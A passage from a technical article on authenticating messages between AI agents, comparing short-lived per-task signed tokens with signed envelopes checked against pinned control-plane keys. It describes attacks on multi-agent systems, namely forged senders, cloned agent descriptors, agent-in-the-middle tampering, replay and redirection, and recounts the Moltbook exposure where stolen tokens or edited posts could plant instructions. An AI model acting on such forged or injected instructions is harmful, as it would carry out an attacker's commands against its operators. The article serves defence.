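# Authenticating messages between AI agents with short-lived signed tokens and pinned control-plane keys

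## Why does a message between AI agents need proof of origin?

Message authentication between AI agents means that before a recipient acts on another agent's instruction, it checks who sent the instruction, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether the sender meant it for this recipient now. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its next actions and can call tools or other agents. Agents often work in groups. Microsoft's *Message-Driven Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes an orchestrator that breaks a request into subtasks and sends each one as a command to a specialized agent.

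Two ways to supply this proof are common. In one, an issuer signs a short-lived token for each task, and the recipient checks the token. In the other, a signature covers the whole message, and the recipient checks it against a public key that its operators installed beforehand (a pinned key). That key usually belongs to the control plane, the service that starts the agents, assigns their tasks and sets their permissions. The cryptography in both is decades older than AI agents, but the use of an AI agent as the recipient is newer.

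### Instructions arrive as text

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out the loop that an agent runs. The program collects the available context, which may include the user's request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of tools and the results of earlier steps. It passes all of this to the language model. The model's output selects a tool, the program calls the tool, and the result may go back into the context for the next round. A tool may itself be another agent. (Their document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that writes the internet's technical standards, so its recommendations are still proposals.)

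A model reads another agent's words in the same stream of text as everything else. A line reading "from the planning agent" is just more text, which anyone can type. The model can judge whether an instruction looks plausible, but that doesn't help against a forgery that matches a genuine instruction word for word. In his slides *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) attributes this weakness to the fact that agents "interpret text as intent". He lists PDFs, emails and the output of other agents among the places where attackers hide instructions.

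So ordinary code outside the model has to check the message before the model receives it. Kasselman and colleagues also bar the model from accessing the agent's credentials, since injected text might lead it to use or disclose them.

### Four attacks on one instruction

Suppose a planning agent decides what should happen to a company's software, a deployment agent installs that software on servers, and a control plane oversees both. The planning agent sends the deployment agent the instruction "deploy build 418 to staging". Build 418 is one version of the software, and staging is the test copy of the live service, where engineers try a version before customers get it.

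Forging the sender takes the least skill, because anyone who can write to the deployment agent's inbox can put the planning agent's name on a message. Sotiropoulos describes a variant for A2A, a protocol for communication between agents. An attacker registers a fake agent under a cloned descriptor (the file that lists an agent's name and abilities). Other agents accept the fake agent and send it coordination messages, and the attacker can then intercept or modify privileged instructions.

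An attacker who sits between the two agents can wait for the real message and change 418 to 401, a build that the company withdrew because of a security hole. The 2025 paper *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* showed in experiments that an attacker could compromise whole systems by manipulating only the messages between agents. In this attack, called "Agent-in-the-Middle", the attacker was itself a language-model agent, with a reflection step that helped it write malicious instructions to suit the context, so a filter that looks for out-of-place text would presumably struggle to catch them.

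In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine instruction to deploy build 418 to staging and resends it unaltered three weeks later, when staging is running build 431. The deployment agent reinstalls build 418, bringing back every bug the engineers have fixed since.

The attacker can also redirect the message. Suppose the payments team has its own deployment agent, staging server and build 418, which is a different program. The planning agent's instruction reaches that deployment agent within seconds, unaltered and under its true author's name, and the agent installs the wrong software on the wrong server.

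This family of attacks has had an official name since December 2025, when the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit whose lists of common vulnerabilities many software teams work from, published its ten most critical risks in agent systems. The list, drawn up with the help of more than 100 industry experts, researchers and practitioners, includes "Insecure Inter-Agent Communication" as entry ASI07 (OWASP, 2025). An OWASP overview that Sotiropoulos reproduces, marked as a release candidate, traces the risk to missing encryption, authentication or "semantic validation", meaning a check on the content of what agents tell each other. It lists tampering, replay and manipulation of an agent's goals as consequences. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, summarizes the risk as messages that attackers can spoof, alter or replay.

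It is less clear how often these attacks happen outside a laboratory. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, the post that launched the list, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that spoofed messages "misdirected entire clusters" of agents, and insist that none of the ten risks is theoretical. But they cite a named incident or exploit for only six of the ten, and ASI07 is not among them. On that evidence, the reason to take ASI07 seriously is more that the attacks are easy than that they have a record of causing losses.

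### Hashes, shared secrets and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a message of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. SHA-256, a very common choice, produces 256 bits. The same bytes always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different messages that share one. If the deployment agent knows the correct hash of its instruction, it will notice that 418 has become 401. But it can't rely on a hash sent with the message, because computing a hash requires no secret, and an attacker who changes the message can replace the hash too.

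A hash-based message authentication code (HMAC) closes this gap with a secret key that sender and recipient share. For a message m and a key k, padded to the hash function's block length, the sender computes

HMAC(k, m) = H((k ⊕ opad) ‖ H((k ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

where H is the hash function, opad and ipad are two fixed constants, ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit (exclusive or) and ‖ joins them end to end. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the results. An attacker without k cannot produce a matching code.

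But anyone who can check such a code can also make one. If every agent in the company holds the same key, the deployment agent learns only that some agent in the company wrote the message. Giving each pair of agents its own key solves that, but it requires n(n − 1)/2 keys for n agents, which is 45 keys for ten agents and 4,950 for a hundred. Even then, if the two agents that share a key later dispute who wrote a message, the code cannot show which of them did, because either could have made it.

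Public-key signatures use one key to sign a message and another to verify it. The planning agent signs with its private key, and everyone else may hold the matching public key, which can only verify signatures. A hundred agents need a hundred key pairs. An attacker who breaks into the deployment agent and copies its list of public keys can't use them to forge other agents' messages. Signed tokens and pinned keys both make use of this separation between signing and verifying.

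A signature protects only the bytes it covers. If the planning agent signs only the sentence "deploy build 418 to staging", an attacker can't forge or alter the message but can still replay it or redirect it to another agent, because the signature remains valid. To prevent both attacks, the planning agent also signs the recipient's identity, the time and a unique message identifier, and the recipient checks them.

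It is easy to sign too little of a message. In *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents*, Velida illustrates OWASP's guidelines for ASI07 with sample code for an imaginary health-data system. As he quotes them, the guidelines call for signed messages, nonces (values that a sender uses only once), session identifiers and timestamps. His sample message includes every field needed to counter the four attacks, among them sender, recipient, timestamp and nonce, but the signature covers only a hash of the payload and a hash of the conversation's context. Unless the payload repeats the other fields, an attacker can take a recorded message, insert the current time, a fresh nonce and a different recipient, and send it with its signature still valid. Velida offers the code as an illustration on a personal blog, not as a finished product.

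A valid signature does not settle whether the deployment agent should carry out a request. Authentication establishes who sent the request, while authorization determines whether that sender is allowed what it asks for. The company might let the planning agent deploy to staging but not to the live service. The deployment agent should then refuse the planning agent's request to "deploy build 418 to production", even though the signature is valid. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) reviewed about 80 sources on the identity of agents and judged authentication the most mature function. They judged that existing authorization standards handle simple cases, where one party delegates to one agent, but do not address longer chains of delegation. An agent with valid credentials may also be acting on instructions that an attacker has planted in it, which authentication cannot detect.

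### Why a secure connection may not be enough

Many companies already encrypt the traffic between their services, and when two agents connect directly, mutual Transport Layer Security (TLS) leaves little need to sign each message as well. TLS is the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. Usually only the server proves its identity, but in mutual TLS both ends present certificates and prove that they hold the matching private keys. If the planning agent opened such a connection straight to the deployment agent, an outsider could neither pose as the planning agent nor change 418 to 401 in transit. Kasselman and colleagues regard mutual TLS with short-lived credentials as strong proof of identity.

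Agents often connect through intermediaries. Kasselman and colleagues list proxies, gateways, load balancers and protocol translators among those that commonly end one TLS session and start another. When a gateway sits between the planning agent and the deployment agent, the deployment agent has a verified connection only to the gateway. It learns about the planning agent only what the gateway passes along, perhaps as a name in a header. This brings back the original problem that anyone in the right position can type a name. Serverless platforms and services shared by several customers can obscure the sender's identity in a similar way.

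Queues widen the gap. In the message-driven design that Microsoft describes, agents exchange commands through a broker or event bus and need not be active at the same time. The planning agent may hand over its instruction and disconnect an hour before the deployment agent collects it. Each agent has an encrypted, mutually authenticated connection to the broker, but the two never connect directly to each other. Someone who controls the broker can carry out all four attacks even though every connection is encrypted. Zhang (2026) points out in another Internet-Draft that transport security protects a message in transit but does not ensure that a task's context stays intact over several hops.

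A signature attached to the message survives these handovers because the gateway or broker passes it on with the rest. But while a TLS session ties the sender's identity to one live connection, a signed message works over any connection, including an attacker's. Kasselman and colleagues therefore require implementers to consider relay and replay wherever a system accepts signed messages outside their intended context. They write that the usual countermeasures are short lifetimes, restrictions on the audience (the recipient for which a message is meant), checks for repeated identifiers, and ties to one specific request. They also note that many deployments authenticate both the connection and the message. That seems right, since an encrypted connection keeps the contents private and a signature alone does not.

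### The Moltbook exposure

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that went viral in January 2026, is a public example of weak proof of origin. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security firm Wiz, describes how the firm's researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and found a database key in the code that it sends to every browser. Such a key is harmless if the database has rules about who may see which rows, but Moltbook's database had none. Anyone with the key could read and write the entire production database, including about 1.5 million authentication tokens belonging to the site's agents. The researcher Jameson O'Reilly had discovered the misconfiguration separately, and 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported it before Wiz published its account.

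The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls these tokens, in effect, an agent's proof of identity. They were bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. Anyone who copied one could post and send private messages as that agent, and those posts and messages would have been indistinguishable from the agent's own.

After Moltbook's first fix blocked reading of the sensitive tables, Wiz could still rewrite existing posts, and it changed one to prove it. An attacker could have inserted instructions into text that thousands of agents were reading. Encrypted connections would not have prevented this, because the posts could be changed in storage. Wiz first contacted the site at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the last vulnerability was fixed at 01:00 the next morning. Wiz's account shows what an attacker could have done but documents no case of anyone doing it.

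Signatures would have given partial protection. If each agent had signed its posts with a private key that only it held, a stolen token would not have been enough to forge a post, and an edited post would have failed verification. But the agents reading the posts would have needed the right public keys. If they had looked those up in the same open database, an attacker could have replaced the keys along with the posts.

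Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that 45.6% of organizations run agents on shared API keys, which are fixed secret strings that a program presents to a service. The recipient cannot tell from a shared key which agent is calling. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity, partly because they tend to be long-lived and are hard to replace.

### What the comparison turns on

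Per-task tokens and pinned keys can both defeat the four attacks on the deployment agent if implemented correctly. They differ in whose key the deployment agent has to trust, and anyone who steals the private half of that key can issue orders in its owner's name. They also differ in revocation, which means invalidating a credential or key before it expires. A leak on Moltbook's scale leaves 1.5 million tokens to replace, each of which works until someone revokes it. A token that expires after a few minutes needs much less attention.

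The remaining difference between the two patterns is in which fields the deployment agent's code must compare and which records it must keep. A message can name its intended recipient and include the time and a unique identifier, all covered by a valid signature, and still do damage if that code checks only the signature.

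## How does a signed token for each task work?

A per-task token is a short signed statement that a named agent may do a named task at a named recipient until a stated time. The service that signs it, the issuer, may be part of the control plane or a separate identity provider. For the instruction "deploy build 418 to staging", the steps are these:

1. The planning agent authenticates to the issuer, for example by signing a short statement with its own private key.
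2. It asks for a token that covers one task at one recipient, in this case a staging deployment at the deployment agent.
3. The issuer looks up whether company policy allows this. If so, it signs a token that expires in five minutes and returns it.
4. The planning agent sends the instruction as the body of a web request and puts the token in the request's Authorization header, after the word "Bearer".
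5. The deployment agent's code checks the token, and only then gives the instruction to the language model.

Many systems run the first three steps with OAuth 2.0, the standard framework for giving a program limited access to a service.

With an issuer, the deployment agent needs only the issuer's public key, and the issuer keeps the record of what each agent may do. The planning agent could instead sign the instruction with its own private key, but the deployment agent would then need the public key of every agent that might write to it and its own record of their permissions.

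The language model never has to handle the token, which is consistent with Kasselman and colleagues' rule on credentials. The access-control vendor Teleport describes a setup in which its software attaches a signed token to every outbound agent request. That token identifies the logged-in user, not a task, but a per-task token could be attached the same way.

### Inside the token

The usual format is the JSON Web Token (JWT), which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the internet's main standards body, published as RFC 7519 in 2015. A JWT is a single line of text in three parts, with dots between them. The header names the signature algorithm and the signing key. The payload holds the claims, which are the token's individual fields. The last part is the signature. The issuer encodes the header and payload in Base64url, an encoding that uses only characters that are safe in a web address,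 and computes

signature = Sign(private key, Base64url(header) ‖ "." ‖ Base64url(payload))

Changing any claim makes the signature invalid. Base64url is not encryption, though, so anyone who sees the token can read it.

Suppose that Maria, a release manager, has asked the planning agent to get build 418 onto staging. The header could be `{"alg": "ES256", "typ": "JWT", "kid": "k7"}`, and the payload could hold these nine claims:

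| Claim | Example value | Meaning | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `https://issuer.example.com` | The issuer | RFC 7519 |
| `sub` | `maria@example.com` | The person for whom the agent acts | RFC 7519 |
| `aud` | `https://deploy.example.com` | The audience, here the deployment agent | RFC 7519 |
| `iat` | `1796637600` | Time of issue: 10:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, in seconds since 1970 | RFC 7519 |
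| `exp` | `1796637900` | Expiry, five minutes later | RFC 7519 |
| `jti` | `b3f1-92ac-07de` | A unique identifier for this token | RFC 7519 |
| `scope` | `deploy:staging` | What the token permits | RFC 8693; the value is local |
| `act` | `{"sub": "planning-agent"}` | The agent that is acting for Maria | RFC 8693 |
| `task_id` | `release-2291` | The control plane's number for the task | Local addition |

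If the planning agent were running on a schedule and no user had made the request, `sub` would name the agent itself and the issuer would leave out `act`.

RFC 7519 makes none of the claims it defines mandatory, so a JWT with no audience or expiry time is still valid. RFC 9068, a stricter standard for OAuth access tokens, requires all six of the RFC 7519 claims in the table. It also requires `client_id`, which identifies the program that requested the token, so a company that followed RFC 9068 would add a tenth claim.

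Under RFC 7519, recipients must ignore claims they do not understand unless the application specifies otherwise. A deployment agent whose code does not recognize a locally added claim such as `task_id` will therefore accept the token for any task that fits the scope. The issuer and the recipient must also agree beforehand on what a scope such as `deploy:staging` permits, because the standard defines `scope` only as a list of strings separated by spaces.

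### Finding the issuer's public key

The deployment agent checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it usually downloads in this pattern. The issuer publishes its current public keys at a web address as a JSON Web Key Set (JWKS), a list in which each key has an identifier. The `kid` value in the token's header, `k7` in the example, identifies which key in the list to use. The deployment agent verifies the signature with that key and normally keeps a copy of the list to avoid downloading it for every message.

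An issuer can change keys without anyone reconfiguring the recipients. It adds a new key to the list, waits for recipients to download the updated list, and starts signing with the new key. A recipient that receives a token with an unfamiliar `kid` downloads the list again.

But the deployment agent can't rely on the token for the location of the keys. An attacker can set up an issuer, publish a key set, and sign a token that names the planning agent, and the signature will verify against the attacker's key. So the operators have to configure in advance which issuers the deployment agent accepts and where their keys are, and the agent should use `kid` only to choose among an accepted issuer's keys. In Teleport's example, which uses the gateway in Amazon's AgentCore service, the operator enters Teleport's address in the gateway's configuration. The pattern therefore still depends on an address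 installed beforehand, though not on a preinstalled key.

Cloud providers run such issuers for their customers. AWS lets a program exchange its AWS credentials for a short-lived JWT that asserts its AWS identity. AWS hosts the matching public keys at an address specific to the customer's account. A service outside AWS can use those keys to verify the signature and admit the program without storing a long-term password for it.

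### A changed build number

The issuer's signature covers the token's header and payload, but not the request body, which contains the instruction. An attacker who controls a gateway between the two agents could therefore change "deploy build 418 to staging" to "deploy build 419 to staging" without invalidating the signature, even if nobody has tested build 419.

The deployment agent checks the token and finds nothing wrong. The signature is valid, the issuer is correct, the audience is the deployment agent, and the token has two minutes left before it expires. The agent hasn't seen the `jti` before, because the attacker altered the original request in transit rather than sending a second copy. The scope allows deployments to staging, and the altered request is for a staging deployment. So the agent installs build 419.

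The token does limit what the attacker can do. A change from "staging" to "production" would exceed the scope, and the deployment agent would refuse it. The payments team's deployment agent would refuse the token because of its audience, and after five minutes everyone would. Within those limits the attacker can write whatever they like, and since this is a bearer token, so can anyone who copies it. (Proof of possession, a fresh signature by the agent that the token names, deals with the copying but in its common form still leaves the body uncovered.)

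One remedy is to narrow the token's permission. RFC 9396 defines a claim called `authorization_details`, which holds structured permissions in place of short scope strings. The issuer could use it to permit the deployment of build 418 only. The deployment agent's code then has to compare the permitted build number with the requested one, probably at the tool call. Ordinary code can't reliably parse the instruction, which is prose, but the installation tool receives the build number as a plain parameter. If the model calls the tool with 419, the code rejects the call. This blocks the wrong build whether someone tampered with the message or the model misread a genuine one.

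This works for build numbers because somebody knows them before the task starts. It is less useful for an instruction such as "find out why the tests are failing and fix it", where the details emerge during the work. The planning agent could instead send the issuer a hash of the whole body to include as a claim, so that the recipient could detect any change. But RFC 7519 doesn't define a claim for this, so the issuer and recipient would have to define their own, and the issuer would be signing the hash of a text it had not read.

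### When the deployment agent passes work on

Build 418 may first need a change to the staging database, which the deployment agent delegates to a database agent. The deployment agent can't forward the token it received, because that token names the deployment agent as its audience and the database agent should reject it. If recipients accepted forwarded tokens, any agent that received one could impersonate the planning agent across the company.

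RFC 8693, a finished standard since January 2020, provides for this with token exchange. The deployment agent authenticates to the issuer, hands over the token it received as the "subject token", and asks for a new one with the database agent as its audience. The issuer validates the old token, consults its policy, and signs a replacement. Maria stays in `sub`, while the `act` claim grows:

`{"sub": "deployment-agent", "act": {"sub": "planning-agent"}}`

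The outermost name is the agent now acting, and the earlier agent's name is nested inside it. Under RFC 8693, recipients may base access decisions only on the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are listed only for information, so a database agent that refused any request originating with the planning agent would be going beyond the standard. The standard also doesn't require the new token to permit less than the old one, and leaves that to the issuer's policy. These gaps are consistent with what Otsuka and colleagues found about long chains of delegation.

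Transaction tokens are a newer approach to the chain. They are short-lived signed JWTs that follow one request through a company's internal services, carrying facts about the user and certain parameters of the call that no service along the way can change. If one parameter is "build 418", a service four steps along can still compare it with what the previous service asked for. The IETF's OAuth working group has been developing transaction tokens. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control*, a post from an open-source project that Cisco started, still listed them as a draft in the second half of 2026.

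*Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) proposes an extension for agents. One token service covers a trust domain, which is a set of systems under a common security policy. Before calling another service, an agent that has received a transaction token requests a replacement from the token service. The replacement keeps the same subject, transaction number, audience and `act` claim, and its scope can narrow but not widen. The `act` claim always names the agent that obtained the original access token, unlike in token exchange, where each new actor wraps the previous ones.

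The changing part goes into a new claim, `agentic_ctx`. In the deployment example, its first version would list the planning agent as both originator and current actor, with a hop count of 1. When the deployment agent requests a replacement token, the current actor changes to the deployment agent and the hop count rises to 2. A recipient can refuse requests that have passed through too many agents. The claim may also include an assurance level, which grades how well the company has established an agent's identity. If the chain's level so far is m and the new agent's level is a, the replacement token's level is min(m, a), so one poorly identified agent lowers the level for the rest of the chain.

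This works only if agents request the replacement tokens. Raut recommends that they do so in general, and requires it only where a company bases decisions on the hop count or the assurance level. An agent that skips the step passes on a token that describes the chain as it was one hop earlier.

I would worry more about the audience.

In Raut's example, the token's audience is the entire trust domain, whereas an ordinary per-task token names a single recipient. The payments team's deployment agent probably belongs to the same domain, so an attacker could redirect the planning agent's instruction there and the audience check would pass. Only some other field, such as a call parameter naming the program, would stop the attack.

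The proposal is also only an individual submission, and its May 2026 version was set to expire on 23 November 2026 under the IETF's six-month limit for drafts.

### Where the first credential comes from

Before the issuer can sign a token for the planning agent, the agent has to prove which program it is. If it uses a password stored in a configuration file, the company still has the shared-key problem, now between the agent and the issuer.

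SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard that lets a program prove its identity without a stored password. A service on the platform inspects the running program from outside, checking details such as its container and account, and issues it a short-lived identity document if they match a registered entry. One type of identity document, the JWT-SVID, is a JWT. It must include an audience, an expiry time and a `sub` claim that holds a SPIFFE ID, such as `spiffe://example.com/planning-agent`. The recipient reads the trust domain, `example.com`, from the SPIFFE ID and verifies the signature with that domain's published keys.

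The JWT-SVID specification is in production use, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts SPIFFE, moved the project to its highest maturity level in 2022. But a JWT-SVID establishes only who the caller is, and is not required to include a scope, an `act` claim or a task. The planning agent would present it to the issuer in step 1 and receive the per-task token in step 3.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) built on SPIFFE in late 2026. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that AWS promised every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity at its re:Invent conference. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* describes a preview that distinguishes between agents running under the same role. A role is a named set of AWS permissions that many programs can share. AWS's older JWT feature issues tokens to roles and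 users, so an outside service presumably couldn't tell apart two agents with the same role. In the preview, each agent gets its own identity, which can be used in access rules and found in activity logs.

AWS bases the identity on evidence from the service that runs the agent. 林 (2026), in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*, reports that AWS's token service compares the program's environment with an identity template before issuing a credential. The credential is either a JWT, valid for at most an hour, or an X.509 certificate, the kind that TLS uses. The feature is in preview and supports Amazon's managed Kubernetes service and AgentCore, its platform for agents. It handles step 1 well, but an agent could complete dozens of tasks in an hour with one such JWT, so per-task permission still has to be added.

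The first step is harder between companies. According to AGNTCY, before an agent can call a partner's agent, somebody normally has to register the caller with the partner's issuer, then exchange and manage a secret. This has to be repeated for each partner and each agent. An IETF draft called Client ID Metadata Documents would let an agent use a web address as its identifier. The partner's issuer would fetch the agent's details and public keys from that address, without prior registration. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to reach tools, recommends this method in its July 2026 revision for cases where no registration exists.

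### What A2A specifies

Many of these tokens would travel over A2A, a protocol that Google announced in April 2025 and the Linux Foundation now runs. AuthZed's *Agent-to-agent (A2A) communication* dates version 1.0.0 to 12 March 2026, and version 1.0.1 followed in May.

A2A has no authentication mechanism of its own. It refers implementers to OAuth 2.0, OpenID Connect (an identity layer on top of OAuth) or mutual TLS, as the blogger kt found in *A2A Protocol Auth, Taken Apart*. Credentials go in the HTTP headers, and each agent lists the authentication it requires in its descriptor, called an Agent Card. Google's pre-1.0 specification, published in 2025, already had this design. It required the client to send credentials with every request and the server to authenticate each one, but left how the client obtains credentials outside the protocol.

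Reusing established methods seems the right choice for a protocol that has to work between companies with different identity systems. But it also means two agents can both conform to A2A while one requires a five-minute per-task token and the other accepts an API key that never expires.

An Agent Card may carry a signature that lets a client confirm the card came from the domain it claims. If clients check it, the signature helps against the cloned descriptors that Sotiropoulos describes, but it does not authenticate the messages that follow.

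Per-task tokens are awkward to use with A2A tasks. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the planning agent sends a message, and the deployment agent may respond by creating a task and assigning its identifier. That identifier does not exist yet when the issuer signs a token for the first message, so the `task_id` in the example has to be the control plane's own number. The protocol also allows very long tasks. If one runs for six hours, the planning agent will need a fresh token each time it asks about progress or tries to cancel.

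Messages sent back to the client need credentials too. A client can choose a web address for receiving updates, and the specification lets it supply a token unique to the task or session, along with authentication details for the sender to use. Without a check like this, anyone who knew the address could falsely report that the deployment had succeeded.

According to AGNTCY, the protocol requires an authorization check on every operation but lets each agent define that check. This is more exact than the claim by AuthZed, which sells authorization software, that version 1.0.0 deliberately omits built-in authorization. An agent can also stop in the middle of a task and report that it needs further authorization. If it is working for another agent, that agent can pause its own task too, and so on until the request reaches a person who can decide.

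The working draft of the A2A specification leaves undefined the scope, format, validity and revocation of the credential returned after the person agrees, and forbids agents to assume that it covers later messages in the same task. A2A does not cryptographically tie a credential to a task identifier. The A2A Project has started work on one possible solution, the *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026), which it labels experimental and subject to breaking changes.

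### AGNTCY's proposal for task permissions

AGNTCY offers what it calls task-based access control, but its rules currently apply to tools rather than tasks. An administrator writes rules for a calling agent, and each rule has a "Tasks" field that lists the names of tools, such as `gmail_find_email`, to allow or deny. A rule can also require approval, in which case the call waits while a person receives a notification showing the caller, the recipient and the tool. The system evaluates the rules at each call, so a policy change can affect the next call without waiting for a token to expire. AGNTCY calls this standing authority, meaning that it belongs to the agent, whatever task the agent is doing.

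The proposal adds authority that belongs to one task. In AGNTCY's example, an engineer asks an orchestrator to find out why a shop's checkout has slowed, and to fix it if that is safe. The orchestrator passes the work to a specialist agent, which can read the logs freely but needs approval to restart the payments service. Both agents pause their tasks, and the engineer sees one specific request in the context of the job they delegated. If the engineer approves, an issuer signs a permission for that restart, and the server that controls the payments service checks that permission before acting.

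AGNTCY has published a sample of the permission and states that its software does not issue it today. The claims resemble those in the deployment token. The engineer is the subject, and a nested `act` claim names two agents. An `authorization_details` claim permits the action "restart" on the payments service, and the sample expires half an hour after the pause. The sample also adds the A2A task identifier, which exists by this stage, and a fingerprint of the key that the presenter must prove it holds. It has no `aud` claim and instead puts the server's address inside `authorization_details`, so the finished format will have to specify where a recipient should look for its own name.

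A server cannot enforce the engineer's original objective, "fix it if that is safe". AGNTCY acknowledges that the objective is free text to help the person decide, and that software can check only the named action, the resource and the task.

A2A messages have the same problem one step earlier. They have no field for the skill or operation the sender wants, so the recipient has to infer it from the text. AGNTCY's rules need a name to match against, which is currently available only when an agent calls a tool. The project therefore proposes an extension in which the sender declares the operation's skill, actions and resources in the message's metadata. Nobody has registered this extension yet. Its central rule is that a declaration may narrow the sender's existing permissions but never widen them, since otherwise a sender could grant itself permissions by declaring them.

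The planning agent's declaration could read "deploy, build 418, staging", and the deployment agent could refuse the message if its text asked for something else. An attacker at the gateway can get past this check by changing 418 to 419 in both the text and the declaration, because the declaration travels in the message, outside the token. The narrowing rule doesn't prevent this, since the planning agent has permission to deploy either build. Unless the issuer has written the build number into the token, the deployment agent receives a valid token with a matching declaration and instruction, and installs build 419.

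## How does a signed envelope checked against a pinned key work?

The gateway attack on the per-task token worked because the issuer's signature did not cover the instruction. A signed envelope includes the instruction in the message body, and one signature covers the body, sender, recipient, task, time and message identifier. The recipient checks that signature against the key it has pinned.

### An envelope for build 418

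In the simplest version, the control plane signs every message. The planning agent submits "deploy build 418 to staging" to the control plane, which builds an envelope with seven fields:

| Field | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `sender` | `planning-agent` | The agent that wants the deployment |
| `recipient` | `deployment-agent` | The only agent that should act on it |
| `task` | `release-2291` | The control plane's number for the task |
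| `body` | `deploy build 418 to staging` | The instruction |
| `issued_at` | `2026-12-07T10:00:00Z` | Time of signing |
| `expires_at` | `2026-12-07T10:05:00Z` | Time after which the recipient must refuse it |
| `id` | `msg-7c41e0` | A unique identifier, for recognizing copies |

The rest happens in five steps:

1. The control plane converts the seven fields to canonical form, which is one agreed byte sequence for a piece of data.
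2. It signs those bytes with its private key and adds the result to the envelope as an eighth field, `signature`.
3. The envelope travels to the deployment agent, perhaps through a gateway or a queue.
4. The deployment agent's code takes the signature out, converts the other seven fields to canonical form, and verifies the signature with the pinned key.
5. If the signature is valid, the code compares the recipient, times and identifier with what it expects, and only then passes the body to the language model.

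Most of the systems described below sign with Ed25519, a scheme with 32-byte public keys and 64-byte signatures. The private key yields a secret number a, and the public key is A = aB, where B is a fixed point on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from A to a on today's computers. To sign a message M, the signer derives another secret number r from the private key and M, and computes

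R = rB,  k = H(R ‖ A ‖ M),  S = r + ka

where H is a hash function and the sum is taken modulo a fixed prime. The signature is the pair (R, S). The verifier recomputes k from the message it received and accepts the signature if

SB = R + kA

For the genuine message, the two sides are equal because (r + ka)B = rB + k(aB). If an attacker at the gateway changes 418 to 419, the deployment agent computes a different k, the equation no longer holds, and the agent rejects the envelope. Finding a new S that satisfies the equation would require the control plane's private key.

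Signing and verifying an envelope takes very little time. Varghese's *Design*, a 2026 plan for securing the agent software Civitas, estimates 30 to 50 microseconds for signing and 80 to 120 microseconds for verifying, compared with half a second to five seconds for a call to a language model.

A long body can be sent separately, with only its hash in the envelope. The deployment agent then has to hash the body it received and compare the result with the hash in the envelope. Code that skips this comparison will accept any body as long as the envelope's signature is valid.

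### Two texts for the same instruction

Most of these systems write their messages in JSON, a text format for structured data. JSON attaches no meaning to the order of an object's properties, or to the spaces between them, so these two texts hold the same data:

```
{"task": "release-2291", "body": "deploy build 418 to staging"}
{"body":"deploy build 418 to staging","task":"release-2291"}
```

Any program that reads the two texts gets the same two values. But a signature covers bytes, and the bytes differ from the third character on, so a signature made over one text fails for the other. This can happen without an attacker if, for example, a gateway parses a message and writes it out again with the fields in another order. It might also happen if the sender and recipient use different programming languages. According to its documentation, *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a Rust library that connects agents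 to A2A, uses a canonical form because common JSON software for Rust and Python orders fields differently.

Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman (2020), in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, also known as RFC 8785, set out rules that give the same bytes for both texts. Software that follows them sorts property names at every level by their character codes, leaves the order of lists alone, removes the spaces between elements, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5), and encodes the result as UTF-8. Both texts above turn into the lower one, and the whole envelope turns into a single line:

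```
{"body":"deploy build 418 to staging","expires_at":"2026-12-07T10:05:00Z","id":"msg-7c41e0","issued_at":"2026-12-07T10:00:00Z","recipient":"deployment-agent","sender":"planning-agent","task":"release-2291"}
```

A change from 418 to 419 survives this process, so it still breaks the signature.

RFC 8785 also restricts the JSON it accepts as input, and some of these restrictions matter for security. For example, it forbids duplicate property names because some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. Suppose the body were structured data containing `"build": 418`, and an attacker inserted `"build": 419` beside it. The verification code might keep 418 and find a valid signature, and the installation tool might then parse the original text again and keep 419. The deployment agent's code should also pass on the data it verified and discard the text it received.

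Large numbers cause a similar problem. RFC 8785 treats every number as a double-precision value, a format that cannot hold every whole number above 2^53. Software that reads 9007199254740993 into this format rounds it to 9007199254740992, so a signature over one would be valid for the other. RFC 8785 therefore requires developers to write such numbers as strings.

Careless parsing can also make a genuine signature fail verification. If the recipient's software reads `2026-12-07T10:00:00Z` as a date and writes it back as `2026-12-07T10:00:00.000Z`, the bytes no longer match the ones that were signed. The software can avoid this by keeping such values as plain strings until it has checked the signature.

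RFC 8785 is an informational, independent submission and is not on the IETF's standards track, although A2A now relies on it for signing Agent Cards.

Developers can also avoid canonicalization altogether. Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Signature (JWS)*, describes the format behind signed JWTs, in which the Base64url text that the sender signs is also the text it sends. The recipient verifies those characters before decoding them, so it never has to reproduce the sender's bytes. The drawback is that the message is no longer readable JSON, and a gateway or an engineer reading logs has to decode it first. Rundgren and colleagues give readability as the main reason for canonicalizing. For two agents that exchange messages through a queue, sending the signed text intact is probably safer, because there is less to get wrong. (HTTP Message Signatures, another standard, cover chosen parts of a web request.)

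### How the key gets into the agent

A valid signature shows only that the holder of a particular private key signed the envelope. The deployment agent can tell that the signer was the control plane only if it has the control plane's real public key. Operators can install that key in three ways.

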